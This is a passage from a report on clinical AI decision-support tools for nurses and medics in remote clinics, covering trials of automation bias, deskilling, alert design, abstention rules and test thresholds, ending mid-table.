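Laboratory results provide a check on that assumption. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered one. They could therefore count both the cases each plan would have missed and the tests it would have wasted.

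In the table, a test is "negative or unindicated" if it came back negative or if the plan included it for a patient with no relevant symptoms. All figures are percentages of the patients in the analysis.

| | Health worker's original plan | After the model's advice | Doctor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria: negative or unindicated test | 52.2% | 48.3% | 22.4% |
| Malaria: missed case | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
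| Urinary infection: negative or unindicated test | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Urinary infection: missed case | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia: negative or unindicated test | 8.2% | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| Anaemia: missed case | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The model did cut unnecessary malaria tests. The study took place in the dry season, when only 2.6% of the patients had malaria, and the model's instructions were to suggest a test only if nothing else explained the fever. Even so, the health workers planned more than twice as many of these tests as the doctors did. Among the patients seen after the software fault was fixed, the rate fell only from 47.9% to 46.5%, which could be due to chance.

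For the other two conditions, the tests that the model added to the plans found only two cases, one from 27 extra anaemia tests and one from 15 extra urine tests. About 11% of the patients in the analysis had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random should have found about three cases. The anaemia numbers are too small to show that the model's choice of patients was worse than chance, but there is no sign that it was better.

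Abaluck and colleagues point out that extra urine tests could still be worthwhile, because they cost about 50 cents each and an untreated infection can be serious. That argument is weaker at a clinic that has to send its samples away.

The doctors were not good at finding anaemia either. They ordered a test for 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to have it. The health workers also ordered tests for 4 on their own, and for 5 after the model's advice. A plan can therefore closely match the doctor's and still miss the disease.

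In one case, good advice led to a worse plan. The model's advice was to start treatment only after a positive malaria test, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have helped, but under the same plan a patient without malaria would also have received it. At a clinic with one nurse, nobody else would read the plan and notice the missing test.

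### Why the academic reviewers saw more improvement

The researchers also asked three academic physicians in Kano to review the notes of 59 patients whose original plans the clinic's doctor had considered especially harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. Two of the academics reviewed each patient's notes, again without knowing which plan was the revised one.

The academics found an error in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. For the same 59 patients, the clinic's doctors had found errors in 93% of the original plans and 90% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The academics were more lenient overall, but they credited the model with a much larger improvement.

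Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. In one example from the paper, a woman with a painful leg had a reading of 163/107, and the health worker planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further. The model's first recommendation was to measure the pressure again and, if it was still high, to treat it before giving the painkiller. This looks like a clear improvement to someone reading the notes.

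The clinic's doctors may have given less credit for such changes because they had met the patients. A woman who comes in with a sore leg may not want to take blood pressure tablets for years, and a plan she won't follow does her little good. But the academics had more training and may have better understood the risk of a stroke ten years later. If so, the model did more good than the clinic's doctors recognised. The study can't show which group was right.

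Reviews based on notes are also weakened by missing information. If a health worker never asks about weight loss, it won't appear in either of her plans, and a reader may think both are reasonable. Missing information can't fully explain the results in Kano, because the academics also had the clinic doctor's notes and the test results.

Abaluck and colleagues checked whether incomplete notes had also worsened the model's advice. They gave it the doctor's account of each patient's symptoms and examination, and the health worker's plan. Helpful recommendations about tests rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and unhelpful ones fell from 49 to 42. Its other advice hardly improved. Better notes would help somewhat, but the model would still give a lot of advice that the doctor would not.

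Prejudice against AI is also an unlikely explanation. The clinic's doctors could sometimes guess which plan was revised, but they tended to give higher ratings to plans they thought the model had influenced.

These results are a reason to be more cautious about the Penda studies, in which doctors found the clearest improvements by reading notes. A study that relies on notes would be more convincing if a second clinician also examined a random sample of the patients, or if the researchers tested that sample for a few common diseases.

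The Kano study hasn't been peer reviewed, and it used o1-mini, an old model. The health workers also knew that a doctor would see every patient, so they had less reason to question the model's advice than someone working alone. They said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. That makes the results more relevant to isolated posts, where health workers have to treat many such patients themselves.

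### Deliberately wrong advice

In Kano, nobody controlled how good the model's advice was. Experiments can show the effect of bad advice more clearly because the researchers decide which advice is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to judge their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

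The doctors with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the doctors given some flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group was right about 62% of the time on the other three.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the gap is automation bias. Some doctors would have missed the diagnosis on their own and got it right only because the advice was good. With bad advice, such doctors may have done no worse than with none.

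*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) compares clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Clinicians read descriptions of patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease often caused by smoking. They assessed two cases on their own and then six with predictions from an AI model, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. In three of those six, the researchers had biased the model to make systematic mistakes.

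On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The normal model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points from the 73% baseline, to about 62%.

The explanations were images meant to show what the model had relied on, and they didn't protect clinicians from the biased predictions. This isn't surprising, because a clinician has to know which part of an X-ray matters to see that the model has relied on the wrong one, and a nurse who knew that would need the tool less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also concludes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

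By these figures, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as a normal one raised it. A tool would therefore improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about 28% of its predictions were biased in this way. But a systematic mistake repeatedly affects the same kind of patient. If a model tends to mistake heart failure for pneumonia in older people, those patients could do badly even while the clinic's average accuracy improves. A nurse who sees three such patients a year would probably never notice the pattern.

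Isolation may make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to it more when it is harder to check. Both findings apply to a nurse with few tests and nobody to ask. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, mentions long shifts and difficult cases among the factors that add to the risk, and a lone medic has many of each.

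Doctors training in general practice in Germany raised similar concerns in interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. They thought having few colleagues to ask made language models more useful, but also made it more tempting to accept a suggestion without checking it. Most insisted that they made the final decision themselves, though three recalled a case in which a model's answer had risked strongly influencing them. These are opinions and memories, so they can't show how often this happens.

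### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Clinicians can follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. In Kano, ignoring good advice was much more common. Per 100 patients, the health workers followed about 44 recommendations that moved their plans away from the doctor's and ignored about 124 that would have moved their plans closer to the doctor's. Penda's officers may have had a similar problem, since they often left valid red alerts unresolved.

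A clinician who ignores good advice gives the same care she would have given without the tool, so the patient loses only a possible benefit, whereas following bad advice can turn a good plan into a harmful one. Training clinicians to be more suspicious of the tool in general reduces both the harm and the benefit of using it.

Suppose a model makes 90 good recommendations and 10 bad ones, and a nurse follows 60% of each. She acts on 54 good recommendations and 6 bad ones. If a course on the dangers of AI persuades her to follow only 30% of each, she acts on 27 good ones and 3 bad ones. This halves the mistakes the tool causes, but also halves its benefit. Useful training would make her more likely to follow good recommendations than bad ones, for instance 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

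Few experiments measure both how often doctors follow bad advice and how often they ignore good advice. The trial in Pakistan was designed to measure the harm from bad advice, and its headline results don't show how often the doctors ignored good advice. A trial for remote clinics should mix good and bad recommendations and include some cases with no advice.

### Does training or experience help?

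The Pakistani doctors made more mistakes when given flawed advice, even after 20 hours of training, so such a course isn't enough to protect doctors. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it didn't include any untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

Some evidence suggests that training helps clinicians benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. The doctors did no better than colleagues with conventional resources, although the model did well alone, so they apparently missed much of the help it could have provided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reports a later experiment, cites other work in which the benefits may have been larger because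 doctors had training in AI. Its own simulated consultations also showed signs of overreliance, so using a tool more isn't always an improvement.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then used a web application with a chatbot. Exercises like this should test whether students can spot wrong advice, not just ask whether they found the chatbot helpful. After 95% of visits, the health workers in Kano said that the model had helped them, but the doctors saw little improvement in the workers' plans.

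Knowing about the medical problem may help a generalist judge the tool's advice more than knowing about AI. The Kano health workers were better at judging recommendations about medicines than about tests, perhaps because they knew medicines better. The review's finding about juniors and non-specialists is consistent with this. If this is right, an hour spent teaching a nurse when to suspect anaemia could protect her from bad advice better than an hour on how language models work, and it would still be useful when the internet was down. No trial has compared these two kinds of training.

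### Working without the tool

Clinicians who use a tool every day get less practice working without it. If their skills fade, they will be worse at spotting the tool's mistakes and less able to manage when it stops working.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found only one study with direct evidence that this happens. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

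The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, or six fewer patients per 100 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients may have differed. For example, if doctors preferred to use the software on patients with a higher risk of cancer, the other patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences. But the study covered only three months on either side, and seasonal changes or a gradual trend could also have contributed.

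A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
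|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. But the study could have missed a modest change, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The others also had many months of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

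Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors get used to working alone again.

That would hardly reassure staff at a remote clinic. A nurse who loses her internet connection was probably using the tool the day before, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. She has no time to get used to working without the tool before the next patient arrives.

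Other evidence suggests that a tool can help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later, independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with the software. Six doctors are too few to rule out a difference in talent. Penda's officers may also have learned from AI Consult.

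Nobody seems to have measured loss of skill among remote nurses or medics, and colonoscopy is a poor guide to their work. A nurse who never learned to read X-rays loses no skill when software reads them for her. She is more likely to lose her ability to take a careful history or decide which of ten feverish children is dangerously ill, if she comes to rely on a tool for those tasks. She also needs these skills to give the tool accurate information.

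Any loss of skill would matter more at an isolated post than in a hospital. A Polish doctor who misses an adenoma may have a colleague nearby, and the patient may have another colonoscopy in a few years. The submarine corpsman who rejected the program's diagnosis and evacuated a man with a bleeding ulcer had only his own knowledge that vomiting blood is serious. A medic with a small crew might see such a case once in a career, so she has little chance to regain a skill through practice before she needs it.

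## How should a tool advise without taking over the decision?

Two tools can give the same advice and have different effects, depending on when the advice appears, how hard it is to ignore and what comes with it. Researchers have tested few of these design choices in remote or isolated clinics. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, of which only two took place in real clinical settings and only three included nurses. Most involved doctors reading images, so some of the findings probably won't hold in remote clinics.

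### Before or after the clinician's own plan

People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to hide the advice until the clinician has recorded her own plan, as the researchers in Kano did.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing software's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the answers together with the X-ray. The other recorded provisional answers first and could then revise them. Those who answered first agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. The extra step didn't make the task take longer. But the software was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers from the start did slightly better overall, even though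 they copied more of its mistakes.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues report a similar result from a trial with 70 US doctors. They gave the doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after they had also seen the model's analysis. A separate group that saw the analysis before answering scored 85%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored at least 87% overall.

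Making a decision before seeing the tool's advice therefore protects a clinician from a bad tool but reduces how much she gains from a good one. Where nobody has yet checked the tool on local patients, the protection probably matters more than the lost benefit. Deciding first may also help a nurse keep her skills up for when the internet is down.

A less obvious flaw of the second-opinion order is that the model may copy the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the model had been given the doctor's answers, and in 3% of the cases where it answered first. A nurse with nobody else to ask could easily take a repeat of her own mistake for confirmation. Developers could reduce this risk by sending the model only her findings and comparing its answer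 with her plan afterwards.

### Alerts that mostly stay quiet

A passive alert stays on the screen until someone reads it. A soft stop makes the clinician acknowledge the alert before continuing, as Penda's red alerts did. A hard stop blocks the order, although some lift after the clinician consults an expert such as a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*.

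Most of the evidence concerns warnings about prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing, but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit. About three-quarters of the studies took place in hospitals, and most did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. All four studies of purely passive alerts reported a benefit, but none was randomised, so it is unclear how much interrupting the prescriber adds.

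Alerts become less effective when there are too many of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports on 24,849 drug interaction warnings in US primary care. Clinicians accepted only 40% of them, even though the system had already filtered out many unimportant ones. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and considered 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

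At the rate of red responses in its first study, Penda's tool would give a nurse who sees 40 patients a day at least one red alert for 14 to 18 of them. Designers could reserve red for mistakes that might kill or disable a patient within days, and put everything else in a list that the nurse can read before the patient leaves. However, she would then leave some useful advice unread.

Silence is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the tool found nothing wrong or that it has stopped working. Red alerts weren't appearing reliably at Penda when the infant with low blood oxygen died. A small mark could show that the check has run, but it shouldn't look like approval, since Penda's green ticks often accompanied treatment errors.

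When a clinician decides not to follow an alert, she should be able to dismiss it in one step and pick a reason from a short list, such as "test not available", "patient can't pay", "already done" or "I disagree", which takes a few seconds. At Penda, such a list could have helped the reviewers separate advice that officers rejected from advice they had no means to follow. A supervisor could then order the missing test kits or correct the alert. The reasons are less certain to improve later decisions, because Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on how they had used a tool.

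### Showing the evidence and the gaps

Explaining a tool's advice has had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured this, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Susanto and colleagues argue that explanations matter more where few confirmatory tests are available, because clinicians there have less other evidence to compare with the advice. For the same reason, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do more harm in those settings.

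It may be safer for the tool to give a plainer explanation that lists the findings it used and the ones it lacked. For a child with a cough, the screen might show "Used: age 2, temperature 39.1°C, 52 breaths a minute. Not recorded: blood oxygen, whether the child can drink." The nurse can check every item against the child, whereas she can't check a coloured patch on an X-ray unless she can read X-rays. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that a language model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, so ordinary software should compile the list from the record.

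Language models are also poor at noticing when information is missing. Sivanathan and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Atman Labs, describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models recognised that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases. With 20% of the information, the figure rose to only 13.8%.

In one imagined case, a 41-year-old woman reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a possible sign of bleeding around the brain. Working only from her description, a model suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. That would be right for most people who give the same description, but a tool that first prompted the clinician to find out how quickly the pain came on would do much better for the few who are in danger.

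This is the argument for requesting a question or an examination before offering a diagnosis. Instructing a model to gather more history isn't enough, and in one test that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, it lowered accuracy by up to 11.3%. But they also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI systems that interviewed users systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead. The participants were not clinicians, so the result may not carry over to a nurse. Still, it favours fixed questions for each complaint, followed by the language model's comments.

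The prompt should also come early. The health workers in Kano ignored most advice to ask more questions or examine the patient further, perhaps because it arrived after they had written their plans. Prompts during the examination would be easier to follow, though each one lengthens the visit.

### Displaying a probability

A tool might show "likely pneumonia" for one patient whose probability of pneumonia it estimates at 90%, and for another at 35%, where pneumonia is only slightly ahead of three other diseases. These patients need different plans, so showing the probability can be useful.

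Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of showing clinicians how certain a model is. In one, showing certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the model conveyed high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking its advice. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. The second result is discouraging for generalists, who would most need help with an uncertain answer.

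A badly calibrated probability, like those the submarine program gave, can be worse than none. Good calibration on average isn't enough either. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which the overall error looked small but the probabilities for under-represented conditions were unreliable. Such a tool could give snakebite a very high or very low probability based on almost no cases. A tool probably shouldn't display its probabilities unless someone has compared them with what happened to similar patients.

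### When should a tool decline to answer?

Abstention means that the tool gives no answer and leaves the case to a person. The simplest version uses a fixed cut-off, so that the tool answers only when its confidence is above, say, 80%. This ignores how well the person would do. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes it from "learning to defer", in which developers also model the performance of the person who takes over. For each patient, the rule is:

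answer if the tool's expected error < the expected error of the person who would otherwise decide; otherwise abstain

"Error" should include how much harm a mistake does, since missing a case of meningitis is much worse than giving an unnecessary antibiotic. The table omits harm and shows only invented probabilities of a wrong decision for three patients.

| | Tool | Specialist | Nurse | If a specialist would decide | If the nurse would decide |
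|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5% | 8% | 20% | Answer | Answer |
| Patient B | 20% | 10% | 35% | Abstain | Answer |
| Patient C | 45% | 15% | 40% | Abstain | Abstain |

Whether the tool should give advice on patient B depends on who is at the clinic. A tool tuned in a hospital would abstain, because the specialist there makes half as many mistakes as the tool. At a remote post, abstaining would leave patient B to a nurse who is wrong 35% of the time, when the tool's advice is wrong only 20% of the time. So a tool for generalists should answer more often than one for specialists, even though its answers will be wrong more often.

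The rule only chooses the smaller of two errors, and for patient C even the smaller one may be unacceptable. The nurse is slightly better than the tool but still has a 40% chance of making the wrong decision. If the tool abstains in a hospital, someone more skilled can take over, but at an isolated post the decision returns to the nurse who needed help. In such cases the tool should offer a safe holding plan, such as treating the most dangerous illness that the available drugs can cure, repeating the examination in two hours, or starting to arrange a transfer that the nurse can still cancel.

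The rule also requires an estimate of how often the person would be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a model and its deferral decision together, so that the model concentrates on cases where the expert is weak. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applies a similar idea to antibiotics. Its algorithm chooses the drug only for patients whose doctors are likely to choose badly. The method depends on knowing how each possible drug would have worked for each patient. A clinic with one nurse lacks this information and has few cases with any known outcome. Developers would have to use error rates from nurses elsewhere, who may be better or worse than she is.

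Abstention can also inflate a tool's published accuracy. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an evaluation of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 96.3% of the time. That figure included only cases above a confidence cut-off, and agreement on the rest was 87.0%. A clinic considering such a tool should find out how many patients the tool declines and who they are.

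### How clinicians react when a tool abstains

The rule assumes that when the tool abstains, people decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 US hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients in respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

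Each clinician first handled three cases alone. In the next six, one group saw all of an AI model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden. The table covers only the conditions for which the tool had a prediction to hide.

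| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Tool abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions stopped the overtreatment they caused, but clinicians still missed about 11 more needed treatments per 100 than they did with no tool. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the missing ones.

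Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than doctors, lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw the bad predictions, while doctors lost 10. With abstention, they came within 5 points of their unaided accuracy, but their missed treatments still rose by 10 points. Among clinicians who had used a decision tool before, missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 for the others. Practice might explain the difference, but the experienced group also included more doctors. These subgroup results are exploratory.

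These were written cases, and the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A real tool would have to estimate this, so it would also show some bad advice and hide more good advice. For a nurse alone overnight, the missed treatments are the bigger worry, because nobody will review the patient in the morning. A more specific message might help, such as "Pneumonia not ruled out. Count breaths and check blood oxygen before deciding on antibiotics." Researchers could test that wording against "the model defers to you" with the same written cases.

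### Which patients should a distant specialist hear about?

Many remote clinics have some specialist backup, perhaps an hour of telephone time a day. A tool could help decide how to use it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that sends each case along one of three routes: the software decides alone, an expert decides with the software's advice, or an expert decides without it. The third route is for cases where the advice would probably mislead the expert. The system includes a penalty for using the expert's time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a related method for experts with limited capacity.

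A simple flag isn't enough if a tool flags 170 of 1,000 patients and the specialist can discuss only 50, because someone still has to choose which 50.

Ranking patients by the tool's uncertainty can waste calls to specialists. Suppose a nurse has a 30% chance of making the wrong decision about each of two patients. One has stomach pain, and calling a surgeon would reduce the risk only to 25%, because the surgeon can't say much without a scan. The other has a rash, and a dermatologist who sees a photograph would reduce the risk to 5%. If the mistakes would be equally harmful, the call about the rash does five times as much good. A model's confidence may also be a poor guide. *OmniMed-Jev* cites work on medical questions in which escalating cases based on the model's own confidence did not improve cost-efficiency.

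Disagreement between the nurse and the tool could also trigger a call, and that call should probably be automatic. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the software's advice were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the software disagreed with them. A clinic that has nurses answer first may therefore get fewer calls when they would be most useful.

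To compare a tool with phoning or writing to a specialist, a trial would have to give some clinics a telephone line and others the line plus a tool. Such evidence is lacking. The telemedicine system in Rajasthan combined a tool with a doctor on video, but its evaluation had no group with the doctor alone.

On a telephone call, the specialist can ask follow-up questions, and a nurse can call because a patient worries her, even if every measurement is normal. A written consultation leaves a record and suits cases that can wait, such as rashes and heart tracings. It would also be the only option for a crew with a 20-minute radio delay. Human advice can also mislead. In the *Do as AI say* experiments, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a colleague.

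The main weakness of a telephone line is that it helps only when the clinician realises she needs it. The first version of Penda's tool had the same problem because officers had to open it themselves. Software that checks every patient can pick out some of the cases a clinician wouldn't have thought to call about, so the tool should be able to add patients to the specialist's list but not remove anyone the nurse wants to discuss.

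### Who should have the final say?

Those who want clinicians to keep the final say argue that software works from incomplete information. The nurse can see how ill a child looks, and she knows whether the road is open and which drugs are in the cupboard. Penda's tool, for example, didn't allow for Nairobi's altitude when assessing blood oxygen. Sivanathan and colleagues add that studies of autonomous systems have often excluded emergencies and vague complaints, so good results don't show that software could safely make decisions for every patient who walks in.

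Opponents argue that clinicians with the final say often disregard good advice, as Penda's officers seem to have done with many valid red alerts. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients did no better. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) cites work suggesting that a person and an AI system together rarely outperform the better of the two alone. If so, letting the weaker one overrule the stronger will sometimes make care worse.

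Hard stops change behaviour, but they can also delay care. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Doctors gave up the second drug after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, though none of them came to harm. At an isolated post, such a delay could last much longer.

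Both arguments can be tested on the case of a two-year-old who weighs 12 kg and has a fever and fast breathing. The nurse decides to treat severe pneumonia with drugs including gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing in overdose. At 7.5 mg per kilogram, the dose should be 90 mg, but she types 900 mg.

The software needs only the weight, the drug and the dose to catch this mistake, and no bedside finding could justify 900 mg, so a hard stop is clearly better than a warning she might dismiss out of habit. In Bell and colleagues' review, dose-range checks improved prescribing in six of the seven studies that isolated their effect.

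There should be a way to lift even this stop, because the same rule would block the correct dose if the nurse had mistakenly entered the child's weight as 1.2 kg. A nurse without a signal can't phone a pharmacist to lift the block, as a hospital nurse could, so the software should make her weigh the child again and re-enter the numbers, then release the order if the dose fits. Some drugs shouldn't have a hard stop at all. Atropine for pesticide poisoning is one, because the right amount can be many times the usual dose.

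Now suppose the dose is correct but the diagnosis is doubtful. The nurse suspects pneumonia, but the tool gives a higher ranking to severe anaemia from malaria, which can also make a child breathe fast. The tool can't settle the question from the record, which won't include the child's pale palms if the nurse overlooked them. Blocking the antibiotic until someone confirms the diagnosis could leave a child with pneumonia untreated overnight, so the nurse should make the final decision.

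The health worker might still dismiss good advice without looking at the child again. The software could require her to enter observations before it accepts her decision, such as the colour of the child's palms and the result of a malaria test if she has one. This takes a few minutes, but she can still give the antibiotic at once.

Autonomous readings also differ in whether a mistake can be caught before it does harm. When software reads a chest X-ray for TB without a radiologist, a sputum test can correct a false alarm before treatment starts, although a missed case may go unnoticed. If software alone decided that a crew member with stomach pain didn't need evacuation, the first sign of a mistake might be a burst appendix.

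## How closely should a clinician check a recommended follow-up test?

When a decision tool recommends a test, a nurse can spend twenty minutes checking the advice or simply do the test. If the test needs only a drop of blood and a paper strip, she should usually do it. If it means flying the patient to a hospital, careful checking is worth her time. Advice to skip a test or send the patient home often needs the closest check, even though it is the easiest advice to follow. These judgments come from comparing the burden of a test with its likely benefit.

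### When a test does more good than harm

Pauker and Kassirer described this calculation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They divided patients into three groups by probability of disease. Below the test threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat, because a positive result would probably be a false alarm. Above a higher threshold, she should treat without testing, because she would have good reason to treat even after a negative result. Between the two thresholds, she should test, and treat if the result is positive.

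The thresholds depend on the disease and its treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it isn't very likely. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies the approach in rural Burkina Faso, notes that the decision to refer a patient to a higher level of care can also have a threshold.

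To find the test threshold, the clinician needs the test's sensitivity and specificity, along with three numbers in the same units: the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (B), the harm of treating someone who doesn't (H), and the burden of the test, including any travel (C).

Imagine testing many patients who all have the same probability of disease, p. The test finds most of the ill ones, and each of those gains B. It also wrongly flags some of the well ones, and each of those loses H. Everyone bears the burden C. Compared with doing nothing, the average value per patient is:

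value of testing = p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H − C

Testing is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when p is higher than:

test threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + C] ÷ [sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × H]

Testing is worthwhile when the proportion of patients who are ill exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the average loss to a well person who has the test, divided by the sum of that loss and the average gain to an ill person. For example, if the loss is 1 unit and the gain is 9, testing is worthwhile when more than one patient in ten is ill.

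*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both thresholds from the values it assigns to four outcomes: ill and treated, ill and untreated, well and treated, and well and untreated. B is the difference in value between the two ill outcomes, and H is the difference between the two well outcomes.

### A bedside test and a flight

Suppose treating an ill patient does 100 units of good, treating a well one does 10 units of harm, and the test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These numbers are invented, but they would suit a serious infection and a fairly safe antibiotic.

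If the nurse can do the test at the bedside, with a burden of 1, the threshold is 2 ÷ 91, or 2.2%. If the patient has to fly to a hospital for it, with a burden of 15, the threshold is 16 ÷ 91, or 17.6%. The test is equally accurate in both places, but the patient must be eight times as likely to have the disease for the flight to be worthwhile.

A flag from the example tool at the start of the report meant a 14% chance of disease in a village and a 47% chance where the disease was more common. A 14% chance justifies the bedside test but not the flight, while a 47% chance justifies the flight if the treatment is also available only at the hospital.

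If the nurse has the drug on hand, she can also treat without a test. This is better than doing nothing when p is above H ÷ (B + H), or 9.1%. The table shows the average value of each choice per patient, compared with doing nothing.

| | 14% chance of disease | 47% chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now, without a test | 5.4 | 41.7 |
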